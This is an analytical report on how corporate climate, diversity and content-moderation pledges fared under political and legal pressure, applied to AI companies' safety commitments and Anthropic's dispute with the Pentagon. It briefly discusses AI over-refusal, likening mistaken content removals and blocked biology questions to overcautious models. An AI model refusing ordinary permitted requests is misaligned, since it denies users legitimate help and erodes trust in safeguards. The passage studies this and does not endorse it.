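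The six largest US banks quit the banking alliance between early December 2024 and early January 2025. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that the departures began after Donald Trump's election victory. BlackRock left the asset managers' initiative in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its work that month. The banking alliance, which had nearly 150 members at its peak, announced on 3 October 2025 that it was shutting down, as Bloomberg reported in *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025). Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reports that the asset managers' initiative survived by dropping the requirement that members commit to the 2050 target.

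Legal threats were probably not the only cause. The incoming administration favoured oil and gas, and banks had commercial reasons to keep lending to them. But officials had been threatening the alliances for two years before the election, and six competitors left within about a month, which suggests that none wanted to be the last big American member.

Leaving an alliance didn't always end the pressure. Vanguard left the asset managers' initiative in December 2022, but the states sued it almost two years later. In February 2026 it settled for $29.5 million without admitting to breaking the law. It promised that for five years it would not press companies to cut their carbon emissions, join groups that require climate commitments, or use the threat of selling shares to influence a company. In Hirschman's terms, Vanguard gave up much of its voice and agreed not to threaten exit. State Street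 still called the lawsuit "baseless", according to Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026).

Jarvis (2026) reports in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed* that on 2 November the judge narrowed the case against BlackRock and State Street but kept claims that Iowa and Nebraska had brought for their electricity consumers. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Texas, Iowa and Kansas that month, and Koenig (2026) reports in *AG Flips May Expand Dem Coalitions, Imperil BlackRock Case* that this could end the lawsuit. But the banking alliance would not come back if Texas dropped the case.

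Texas took BlackRock off its blacklist in June 2025. Bernd (2026) reports in *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* that the firm has regained the support of the state's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them.

### Shareholders rejected the anti-ESG proposals

Opponents of ESG were much less successful in shareholder votes. In the 2026 season up to the end of May, their proposals won an average of 1.7% of the vote, while proposals in favour of ESG won 13.3%, according to *ESG and Anti-ESG Shareholder Proposals in 2026* (Perry, Walsh and colleagues, 2026). No proposal from either side passed, but one climate proposal reached 47%. Three activist shareholders filed more than 60% of the anti-ESG proposals. Under the federal rule on shareholder proposals, companies can keep a topic off the ballot for a time after it wins less than 5%, so these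 activists often have to change the wording or move to another company.

*It's Not That Investors Oppose Anti-ESG Proposals…* (2025), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, disputes that such results vindicate ESG. Pro-ESG proposals averaged under 10% support that year, even though their supporters had been filing them for decades. It is fair to warn that a vote against one side isn't necessarily support for the other, since many big investors simply vote with management. But the argument that the two sides did almost equally badly looks weaker after 2026, when support for ESG proposals was nearly eight times as high as for anti-ESG ones. Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026) puts average support for environmental and social proposals over the whole season at 15.2%, excluding those from conservative groups.

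Opponents of ESG won more support when they asked for tighter controls. A 2024 proposal at Microsoft about AI training data did well, and similar proposals still won about 10% of the vote in 2025 and 2026, around six times the average for anti-ESG proposals.

Officials have since begun to change how shareholders vote. Texas sued ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investors on voting, claiming that they presented advice influenced by ESG as objective. Judges have temporarily blocked laws restricting such firms in Oklahoma, Kansas, Indiana and Texas, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026). Simpson Thacher also reports that in August 2026 the federal regulator sent the White House a proposal to abolish the rule that requires companies to put shareholders' proposals on their ballots. State law would then decide whether companies must include these proposals. Both supporters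 and opponents of corporate pledges would lose the federal rule, as would any Anthropic shareholder who hoped to use it to file a proposal in late 2027.

### Lawsuits and online campaigns against diversity programmes

The campaign against corporate diversity programmes grew out of *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in June 2023 that universities may not use race as a factor in admissions. The decision gave opponents of corporate programmes a precedent to cite, although it didn't cover employers, which federal law had prohibited from hiring by race since 1964. Two weeks after the ruling, 13 Republican attorneys general warned the 100 largest American companies that they would face legal consequences if they treated people differently by race.

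Edward Blum, the activist behind the Harvard case, then turned to private employers. His American Alliance for Equal Rights sued two large law firms over fellowships for students from under-represented groups. Both firms opened the fellowships to everyone within about two months, and Blum dropped the suits. Other employers could see that changing a programme's eligibility rules cost much less than defending them in court.

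In 2024 the activist Robby Starbuck showed that an online campaign could also work. He collected details of a company's diversity policies, partly from employees, and publicised them to its conservative customers. He began with Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and garden shops with many rural customers. Within three weeks the company said it would eliminate its diversity jobs and goals, stop sponsoring gay pride festivals, and drop its targets for cutting carbon emissions. John Deere and Harley-Davidson made changes that summer, and Walmart followed in November. Starbuck chose companies whose customers were likely to be angry. Smith & Wesson and Bud Light had been vulnerable mainly for the same reason.

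President Trump turned these complaints into federal policy on 21 January 2025. His executive order made government contractors certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law. A false certification could bring triple damages under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies for deceiving the government to get paid. Each federal agency also had to name up to nine large organisations it might investigate, such as listed companies, universities and foundations. The order didn't specify which programmes were illegal, so cautious companies had reason to drop lawful ones too.

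The government began collecting money under this policy in 2026. That August, an accounting firm agreed to pay $21.5 million over claims that it had used workforce diversity goals to influence hiring and promotion while certifying that it did not discriminate. Blum's group brought the case under a provision that lets private parties sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. In November, a defence contractor agreed to pay about $29.5 million in a two-part settlement without admitting wrongdoing.

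Other officials have pressed companies in the opposite direction, though with less power. Comptrollers including New York City's wrote to companies in August 2026 about their retreat from diversity programmes.

### Target and Costco

Target cut back its diversity programme in the same week of January 2025 that Costco, another of the largest American retailers, defended its own. The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, had proposed that Costco report on the programme's risks. Costco's directors unanimously opposed the proposal, arguing that a varied workforce helped the company choose its products and serve its customers, and more than 98% of the votes at the annual meeting on 23 January went against it. Four days later, 19 Republican attorneys general asked Costco to end the programme or explain why it had not, but the company kept it.

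On 24 January Target announced that it would end its racial equity programme and diversity goals, and stop taking part in outside surveys on diversity. Target had cultivated Black shoppers and suppliers since the murder of George Floyd in 2020 in its home city, Minneapolis, and many of them felt betrayed. Jamal Bryant, a pastor in Georgia, organised a 40-day boycott from early March.

In the quarter that ended in early May, Target's comparable sales, which exclude newly opened stores, fell 3.8%, while Costco's rose 6.6% in the United States in almost the same period. This contrast, which supporters of diversity programmes often cite, is weaker evidence than it seems, because about half of the ten-point gap existed before either company's decision. Costco was growing by about 5% the year before, when Target's comparable sales were flat. Target also sells more clothing and home goods, which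 shoppers put off buying when they worry about prices, as they did that spring because of new tariffs.

Target's chief executive, Brian Cornell, blamed the decline on tariffs, weak consumer confidence and the reaction to the January announcement, but said the company could not reliably separate their effects. He had an interest in blaming conditions outside his control, so his mention of the reaction is some evidence that it mattered. The sales figures are consistent with a boycott that cost Target anything from very little to several hundred million dollars in the quarter. Household purchase records, like those in the Goya study, could narrow this range by showing whether the customers who left were the ones the decision had angered.

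Target had already lost conservative customers. In May 2023 conservatives attacked its Pride month merchandise, and it moved or withdrew some items after threats to its staff. Comparable sales fell 5.4% that quarter. The company said the reaction was partly responsible, though here too shoppers were cutting back on clothes and furniture. By 2025 conservatives had reason to doubt Target's change of position, which liberals had reason to resent, whereas Costco had never seemed likely to give in to either group.

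### Advertisers, platforms and Meta

Content-moderation pledges are promises by online platforms, and by the companies that advertise on them, to hide or stop funding certain lawful but harmful material. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). It gave advertisers and platforms shared definitions of harmful content, such as hate speech and terrorism, so that companies could avoid advertising beside it. Members could decide how to use the definitions.

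The attack on GARM closely followed the one on the climate alliances. In July 2024 Jordan's committee published a report accusing GARM of organising illegal boycotts of conservative media. On 6 August Elon Musk's platform X, which had lost many advertisers after he bought it, sued the federation and several members, claiming they had conspired to withhold billions of dollars in advertising. Two days later the federation closed GARM. It denied the accusations but said they had drained the small organisation's money and staff.

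The Federal Trade Commission applied the same theory in a June 2025 merger settlement. It allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on condition that Omnicom not agree with others to steer advertising away from media because of their political views. An individual advertiser may still tell Omnicom to avoid any site, but the condition makes it hard for advertisers to act together through the company that buys most of their advertising space.

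The platforms' own rules have much stronger legal protection. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. Texas barred them from removing posts because of the opinions expressed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases over both laws back to the lower courts because they had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform choosing what to include in its main feed is engaged in expression, much like a newspaper editor, and that a state may not override those choices just because it wants a different balance of views.

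Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed but questioned how far this protection extends. She asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it lets a large language model decide which posts are "hateful". An AI company that defended its model's refusals as free speech would face much the same question. Judge Lin did not need to answer it in Anthropic's case.

Six months after *Moody*, Meta voluntarily gave up much of the content moderation that the ruling had protected. On 7 January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Facebook and Instagram would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely instead on notes written by users. Meta also allowed harsher language about immigration and gender, and limited its automatic filters to illegal material and the most serious violations. Three days later it ended its main diversity programmes.

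Zuckerberg had been under pressure for years. Jordan's committee had threatened to hold him in contempt of Congress, and Trump had threatened him with prison. When asked on the day of the announcement whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump said, "Probably." But Zuckerberg had never been comfortable with policing political speech, and he also had a good practical reason to change. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes, which is the same kind of fault as over-refusal in an AI model.

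The results suggest a trade-off. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta reported about half as many mistaken removals in the United States as in the previous quarter, but violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of what people saw on Facebook to about 0.09%. These are Meta's own figures and cover only the kinds of harm it chose to measure. Advertisers did not punish the company, whose revenue grew 16% that quarter. With GARM gone, they also had no joint body through which to object.

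### Why joint pledges were easier to break

An alliance gives its opponents evidence by publishing a list of its members and what they have agreed to do. Members can also leave easily, since a bank need only issue a short statement and doesn't have to change its lending. Each departure makes the remaining members more conspicuous. The alliance itself has few staff and little money to defend a lawsuit, and the members who could afford to defend one have more to gain by leaving.

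Pledges that one company makes alone avoid most of these problems. Costco acted alone, so its opponents could not accuse it of conspiracy and had to persuade its shareholders or prove that a particular programme was discriminatory. But a pledge that is easier to defend in court is not necessarily more likely to last. Zuckerberg controlled Meta and had a recent Supreme Court ruling in his favour, and he used that freedom to loosen its content-moderation rules.

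If one company withholds something, others will supply it. Joint pledges would do the most to address this problem, but opponents can use antitrust law against them, then argue that it is futile for any company to continue alone. AI companies that want to slow down together face the same difficulty.

### Dropping the label and keeping the practice

Many companies that withdrew from public pledges kept at least part of the underlying policy. After the six largest US banks left the banking alliance, five still had their own climate targets and Wells Fargo had abandoned its own, according to *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* by the Sierra Club, an environmental group. The Sierra Club considered the remaining targets too weak and pointed out that the banks were still financing new fossil-fuel projects. Its account dates from early 2025, and banks may have weakened their targets since.

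The banks that returned to Texas in 2022 may have done something similar. Garrett and Ivanov found little public sign that the banks had changed their policies before declaring that they complied with the law. JPmorgan attributed its lending decisions to "ordinary business reasons", including risks to its reputation, and did not mention climate goals as such. Texas therefore changed how the bank described its policy, though perhaps not the policy itself.

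The consultancy PwC examined climate reports from more than 4,000 companies in 2025 and found that 47% had kept their targets, 37% had made them more ambitious and only 16% had weakened them. However, these companies had chosen to report, so they were more committed than companies in general. Some companies were also keeping quiet about their targets before Trump's return. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole found that almost a quarter of the companies it surveyed with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them.

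Changes in companies' diversity language are easier to see than changes in their practices. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 53% of the 100 largest listed American companies had adjusted the diversity language in their 2025 annual reports. Target renamed its "supplier diversity" team "supplier engagement". Outsiders can't tell from a new name whether the old programme continues, and they may soon have less data to check. In July 2026 the federal employment commission voted to begin abolishing the annual reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher.

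Quietly continuing a diversity programme is also riskier than quietly keeping a climate target. A bank breaks no federal law by keeping a climate target without advertising it, but a government contractor that certifies it has no illegal diversity programme and quietly keeps one risks a suit under the False Claims Act, possibly from its own employees, who can claim a share of what the government recovers. The defence contractor that settled in November 2026 was accused of knowingly keeping such a programme while certifying that it had none.

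Keeping a practice quiet protects it from campaigners but also makes it easier to abandon, because nobody outside the company expects it to continue. In December 2024, for example, YouTube told its moderators to leave up more rule-breaking videos that they considered to be in the public interest. Up to half of such a video could now break the rules, compared with a quarter before. YouTube did not announce the change, which became public only when the New York Times reported it six months later.

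## Why do some reforms provoke a lasting backlash and others not?

Laws, like little-publicised corporate policies, are easy to abandon when nobody defends them. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik follows American reforms after Congress passed them and asks why some lasted and others did not. David Baron of Stanford and Daniel Diermeier of Northwestern studied the people who fight a reform, modelling the fight as a bargain between a company and its critics. Their model gives a rough test of when a company will keep a safety commitment.

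### Reforms with defenders and reforms without them

In Patashnik's account, a reform lasts when it creates beneficiaries who will defend it and weakens the groups that could bring the old rules back. Airline deregulation did both. In 1978 Congress let airlines choose routes and fares, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had kept competitors out, closed at the end of 1984. By then new airlines had entered and the older ones had reorganised their networks, so few companies wanted the old rules restored. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed many exemptions to pay for lower rates, did not last as well. Most taxpayers gained a little and lost interest, while every industry that had lost an exemption had a strong reason to ask for it back.

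A reform can also create its own opponents. Patashnik's *Countermobilization* (2023) traces backlash to policies that impose losses, overreach, or challenge arrangements people value. SoRelle (2025), in a review also titled *Countermobilization*, describes what Patashnik thinks a sustained backlash requires. People need a motive, usually the belief that the policy will cause them a substantial loss. They also need the means to organise and an opportunity, such as an official who will take their side. American politics offers many opportunities because a group that loses in Congress can try the courts or a state government.

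The Affordable Care Act of 2010 helped millions of Americans get health insurance, but it also imposed a tax penalty on many who went without. Republicans spent years promising to repeal the law. By the time they controlled Congress and the presidency in 2017, the help with insurance had defenders because many voters stood to lose their coverage, and the Senate rejected repeal by 51 votes to 49. That December, Congress cut the penalty, which had almost no defenders, to zero.

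Patashnik also examined reforms that provoked no comparable backlash, including the bailout of American savings banks. Studying only backlashes couldn't show what causes them, because the same conditions might be just as common among reforms that provoked none. The bailout fits his theory well, since its cost fell on taxpayers in general, who rarely organise.

### Reactions that aim to restore something

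In *Conceptualising backlash politics*, Alter and Zürn (2020) count a reaction to a loss as backlash only if it aims to return to an earlier social condition, has goals or tactics that break with normal politics, and has enough support or attention to enter mainstream public debate. Nostalgia, emotional appeals and broken taboos often intensify the reaction. Backlash may fade, create a lasting political division, or restore the earlier condition.

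In *Backlash politics against European integration*, Kriesi (2020) applies a definition of backlash politics to Brexit. He finds that the radical right's hostility to the European Union qualifies as backlash because it is nationalist and looks backwards. The radical left also mobilises discontent with the Union, but mostly without aiming to return to the past.

The Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic comes close to meeting all three requirements for a backlash. Officials wanted to return to the practice of contractors not telling the military how to use their products. Their use of the supply-chain-risk designation against an American company was extraordinary, and the quarrel made headlines for months. QuitGPT also got plenty of attention, but it demanded a new commitment from OpenAI rather than a return to an old one, and cancelling a subscription doesn't break a political norm.

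In *Toward a Theory of Backlash*, Mansbridge and Shames (2008) define backlash as a group's use of coercion to keep or recover power that someone has challenged. Persuasion doesn't count, however conservative the message. They draw mostly on conflicts over feminism in the United States, but the reaction to Reconstruction after the Civil War fits their definition especially closely. Hundreds of thousands of formerly enslaved men voted in the South, and some Black candidates won office. White Southerners responded with violence, poll taxes and literacy tests that eventually drove Black voting close to zero. Mansbridge and Shames also cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If that holds for power, the group losing it will often fight harder than the group gaining it.

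The sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argue that opponents form a movement of their own when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and the opponents can find political allies (*Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity*, 1996). The Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed US constitutional ban on sex discrimination, met all three conditions. Congress approved it by large majorities in 1972, and 30 states ratified it by the end of the following year. Phyllis Schlafly then built a national campaign against it, and the amendment stopped three states short of the 38 it needed. Because her campaign relied largely on persuasion, much of it would not count as backlash under Mansbridge and Shames's definition.

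One side's success doesn't always produce an equal opponent, though. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021) compared 26 gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups from 1945 to 2015. It found large differences between the two movements, although theorists had expected opposing movements to be roughly symmetrical.

### Does "backlash" explain anything?

These scholars disagree about which events count as backlash. Patterson, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy backlash*, reviewed the literature on climate policy and found that researchers use the term variously for reactionary behaviour, interest groups defending themselves, people resisting domination, and ordinary politics. The reviewers warn against forcing a single meaning on the term, because one episode can be ordinary in some respects and extraordinary in others.

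SoRelle raises a similar objection to Patashnik. She doubts that patients who organise against the cost of their health plans are doing anything unusual, and suggests keeping the word "backlash" for people who fear a loss of status. Her best example is the campaign in North Carolina against anti-discrimination protections for transgender people. The campaigners felt that their standing in society had fallen, though they weren't about to lose money or benefits.

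If extraordinary tactics are part of what "backlash" means, calling a campaign a backlash can't explain why its tactics were extraordinary. Patashnik's conditions are more useful because an observer can check in advance who will lose from a policy and whether they are organised. But an observer who looks back at a successful campaign may be tempted to assume that it must have had the means and the opportunity.

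Anyone who calls the campaign against corporate diversity programmes a backlash should also use the word for the 2025 boycott of Target. Both tried to reverse a change and bring back an earlier policy, so both qualify under Patashnik's broad definition.

The scholars' most practical disagreement is about what opponents want. If they object to a material loss, a company can compensate them. Patterson (2023) argues in *Backlash to Climate Policy* that backlash comes instead from contested legitimacy, which would explain why it is more volatile and hostile than normal disagreement. Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic was seizing veto power is about legitimacy. Material loss does not explain the anger well if, as Anthropic claimed, its limits had never affected a mission. Amodei's offer of technical help also left open who should decide.

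### Bargaining between activists and companies

*Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) uses its title phrase for conflicts that people settle without relying on the law or the government. An activist who can't get a bill through Congress may find it easier to persuade a company with a brand to protect.

The Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old forests. Few consumers bought directly from Boise Cascade, so the group pressured shops that sold or used its wood. The copying chain Kinko's agreed quickly, and the home-improvement chain Home Depot agreed later. Its rival Lowe's gave in before the group ran any advertisements. Boise Cascade then faced losing part of its market and gave in too. Hegseth's order to contractors and the investors' appeal to Anthropic's banks used the same indirect method.

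Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, reduce such a campaign to a demand, a reward for accepting it (*r*) and a harm for refusing (*h*). The company compares its profit if it accepts with its profit if it refuses. It concedes if

profit after conceding + *r* ≥ profit under current practice − *h*.

The company concedes when doing so would hurt it no more than the threatened harm and the lost reward combined. The authors compare this to extortion because the campaign leaves the company worse off whether or not it concedes.

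Some companies refuse on principle to bargain with activists, however much harm is threatened. The activist can't be sure which kind of company it faces, so Baron and Diermeier give each target a probability *p* of being willing to bargain. Weaker targets, with a higher *p*, face harsher campaigns. The activist has to carry out a threat only if the company refuses, so it can threaten more when it expects the company to give in. In the worked example, the threatened harm is proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*), so a company that is 75% likely to bargain faces three times the threat of one that is 50% likely.

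In that example, a careful company faces as large a further demand as a careless one, because the activist asks for a fixed improvement on whatever the company already does. A company that concedes also wants its rivals to bear the same cost. When Citigroup accepted the Rainforest Action Network's demands on lending, its chief executive offered to urge Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase to follow. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, which also binds its competitors, is consistent with the same incentive.

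Companies can also regulate themselves before anyone threatens them. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016) describes how more firms began to do so once campaigns through suppliers and customers had made them vulnerable. *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron, 2014) adds the threat of legislation. In Baron's model, a company tightens its practices just enough that legislators can no longer agree on a stricter law. The more it lobbies, the less it needs to regulate itself. Activists can push it to regulate itself more by drawing the attention of key legislators' voters to the issue, which makes lobbying more expensive. If some AI companies made safety promises to prevent a stricter law, those promises are secure only while such a law remains a threat.

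### A cost test with Anthropic's figures

Baron and Diermeier had activists in mind, but their comparison also works when a government department demands weaker limits. A company keeps a commitment while the expected cost of opposition is below the expected cost of dropping it. If *q* is the chance that opponents follow through and *d* is the expected cost of dropping the commitment, the company should keep it when

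*q* × (*h* + *r*) < *d*.

The cost of dropping it includes lost staff, customers and trust, less whatever the company saves by no longer keeping its promise.

In February 2026, Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, and its annualised revenue was about $14 billion. Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most 1.4% of a year's revenue, and probably less, because the $200 million was a ceiling for the whole contract.

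The designation threatened much more. The unconfirmed "billions" that Anthropic later claimed to have lost must mean at least $2 billion, which gives these results:

| Estimate | Cost | Share of $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Contract only | $0.2 billion | 1.4% |
| Contract, plus a 50% chance of losing $2 billion | $1.2 billion | 8.6% |
| Contract, plus a certain loss of $2 billion | $2.2 billion | 15.7% |

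The 50% is only an illustration, and the claimed losses may already include the contract. Lost revenue also overstates the damage, because a company that loses a customer saves the computing power it would have used to serve them. But a lost customer might have stayed for years.

These sums are large relative to revenue but small relative to Anthropic's value, which investors put at $380 billion that month. If abandoning the limits would have lowered that value by more than about 0.6%, refusing cost less, even on the highest estimate in the table. A loss of that size is plausible because Anthropic markets itself as the careful AI company.

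The calculation changes if Anthropic took the broadest version of Hegseth's threat seriously. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft had stopped dealing with the company, it might have lost nearly everything. A 1% chance of losing $380 billion is an expected loss of $3.8 billion, more than any figure in the table. Anthropic's belief that Hegseth had no authority to give such an order may therefore have mattered more to its decision than the contract.

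The same demand would be far more dangerous to a start-up that earned 80% of its revenue from the Pentagon, because losing that business could close the company. Dropping the limits could not lead to a worse loss. Smith & Wesson was closer to this position, because the gun owners it had angered made up most of its market.

### What the test leaves out

The test can't detect conviction when refusing would also harm the company less than agreeing. Amodei said he could not in good conscience agree, and that may be the whole explanation, but a chief executive who considered only the company's interests could also have refused. A commitment that a company kept while expecting to lose by it would be clearer evidence of conviction.

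Staff departures are hard to include in the formula because employees may leave together. Losing a few researchers would barely affect a company's finances, whereas the walkout threatened at OpenAI in 2023 would have left it with almost no staff. An executive who averages the two possibilities could badly misjudge how much breaking a promise would harm the company.

A concession also sets a precedent. If Anthropic had removed its limits for the Pentagon, other governments and large customers could have asked for the same terms. The Pentagon could also have made further demands. A company that has given in once looks more willing to bargain, and in Baron and Diermeier's model that invites a harsher threat. A promise to ask for nothing more would offer little assurance, since a defence secretary can't bind his successor.

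Opponents also have reputations to protect. The designation didn't change Anthropic's terms, but it showed other suppliers that Hegseth carried out his threats. An official who expects to negotiate with many companies may therefore punish one even when doing so is unlikely to change its position.

### What the theories predict for AI commitments

Taken together, these theories suggest that an AI company's commitment is more likely to last when:

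- people who benefit from it know that they do, and have some influence over the company
- those who lose by it lose little, or would find it hard to organise
- no powerful institution believes the company has taken over its decisions
- opponents can't easily enlist a court, an agency or a key supplier, as they did against the climate alliances
- hostile customers provide little of the company's revenue
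- the company has a record of refusing similar demands
- legislators might otherwise pass a stricter law

Most safety commitments do badly on the first condition. People will never find out that a safeguard saved them from an epidemic, but a student notices at once when a biology question gets blocked. American car makers had a similar problem in 1974, when federal rules led them to build cars that wouldn't start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers were furious, and Congress abolished the requirement that October, though cars still had to have belts. The comparison suggests that over-refusal could turn customers against safeguards they would accept if they encountered them less often.

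The conditions can also have opposing effects. Anthropic's military limits offended a powerful institution with many ways to retaliate, so the theories of backlash correctly predict a fierce reaction. But the Pentagon's own contract was a small part of Anthropic's revenue, which made the Pentagon easier to refuse. A company may have good reason to keep its promise despite a severe backlash, while another may give in to a mild complaint from its main customer.

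Deciding how much to publicise a commitment is harder. Celebrating it gives opponents the sign of success that Meyer and Staggenborg think brings them together, but people can't defend a commitment they haven't heard of. A company may be able to avoid this problem by writing the commitment into contracts with customers who want it. Those customers would know what they stood to lose and could sue to keep it, so the company wouldn't need to make it a public cause.

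## Which commitments have AI companies weakened, and did outside pressure cause it?

AI companies have weakened at least three well-known promises since 2024. OpenAI stopped banning military use of its models, Google withdrew a pledge not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools, and Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Outsiders had some reason to want each change at the time, but there is little evidence that their pressure caused any of them. Outsiders more clearly influenced several promises that companies strengthened in 2026.

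### How well have companies kept their promises?

The most detailed check of the 2023 White House pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in 2025 by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and scored 16 companies, including Apple, which had signed in July 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

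The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such content received full marks.

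A low score may mean only that a company disclosed little, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. The study also covers a single period, so it can't show whether a company's conduct got better or worse, or whether the pledges affected it.

The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

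The institute is not neutral. It organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it publishes the grades to put pressure on companies' reputations. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts share the institute's concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release open-weight models, which leave customers to choose their own safety controls. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but his main evidence was that five of the nine companies had answered it.

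Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, although the company dropped its best-known promise in between. The grade is an average of 37 indicators, so a large change in one can have little effect on it. Comparing the old and new wording of a promise is a better way to see what a company has given up.

### What evidence would show the cause?

A company might have weakened a promise because officials, investors or customers pushed it to, because of competition, or because its own leaders changed their minds. A company that gave in to a threat may not want to admit it, so its stated reason isn't enough to establish the cause.

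A draft of the change written before the threat would show that the threat didn't start it. Board minutes or sworn testimony could show who had asked for the change and what the directors were worried about. If companies that nobody had threatened made the same change, the threat was probably unnecessary. If a company gave in to a demand, the change should roughly match what its opponents asked for.

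No drafts or board minutes for the three changes appear to be public, so outsiders have to rely on dates, public statements and comparisons between companies.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned weapons development and, separately, "military and warfare" uses. The new version dropped the second ban but still barred customers from using the service to harm people or to develop or use weapons.

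After The Intercept reported the change, OpenAI said it had wanted universal rules that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission. It was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the old wording did not make clear whether it allowed such work. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said days later that many people had read the old rule as a ban on uses the company considered beneficial.

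Demand from government customers best explains the change. An agency wanted help that the old rule seemed to forbid, and OpenAI changed the rule but kept its ban on weapons. It later partnered with Anduril in December 2024 and won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. There is no public sign that officials threatened the company, and Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts came two years after the rule change.

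Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also stood to gain from the change. In October 2023 it had suggested military uses for OpenAI's image generator to the Pentagon, according to slides that The Intercept later published. The slides don't show that Microsoft asked for the change. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats seven weeks before the change. The new board may have been more willing to accept military work, but there is no public evidence that it discussed the policy.

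Other companies moved in the same direction without any known threat. Anthropic put its models on classified networks in June 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors that November. The Future of Life Institute says that companies that had once banned military applications gradually reversed their position between 2024 and 2026. Much of this change therefore began under President Biden, whose administration was asking AI companies for more safety commitments. Some executives may have come to believe that democracies needed better military AI, but they also had a new market to sell to, and the public record isn't enough to separate the two motives.

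### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and says it will respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it doesn't rule out any type of product.

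In a blog post, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Hassabis and DeepMind's other founders had reportedly insisted, when Google bought the company in 2014, that nobody use its technology for military purposes, so he had either changed his mind or accepted a decision he would once have resisted.

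Google made the change 15 days after Trump returned to office, while it was fighting federal antitrust cases, so it had good reason to seek the administration's favour. But no official is known to have asked for the change. The day after the change, Google told its staff that it was dropping diversity hiring targets and, as a federal contractor, was reviewing its programmes in light of court decisions and Trump's executive orders. It gave no such explanation for changing its AI principles. The omission is slight evidence against official pressure, since Google might have admitted to obeying an order but not to trying to please the president.

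Commercial competition explains the timing at least as well. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all moved closer to the military during 2024, which left Google with unusually strict public limits. In 2022, while its old pledge was in force, Google was one of four companies to win a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. But the pledge could have ruled out some of the work its rivals were now seeking.

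Investors probably had little to do with the decision. Alphabet's founders hold most of the votes, and there is no known shareholder campaign against the weapons pledge. Employees may have mattered more, because they had won the pledge and were its most obvious defenders. Their position was weaker by 2025, after Google dismissed about 50 people in April 2024 over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Patashnik's theory of reform would predict the result, since the pledge was easier to withdraw once protesting had become riskier for employees.

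### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's case has the most evidence, but its timing is also the most misleading. The company released version 3.0 of its scaling policy on 24 February 2026, coincidentally the same day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum.

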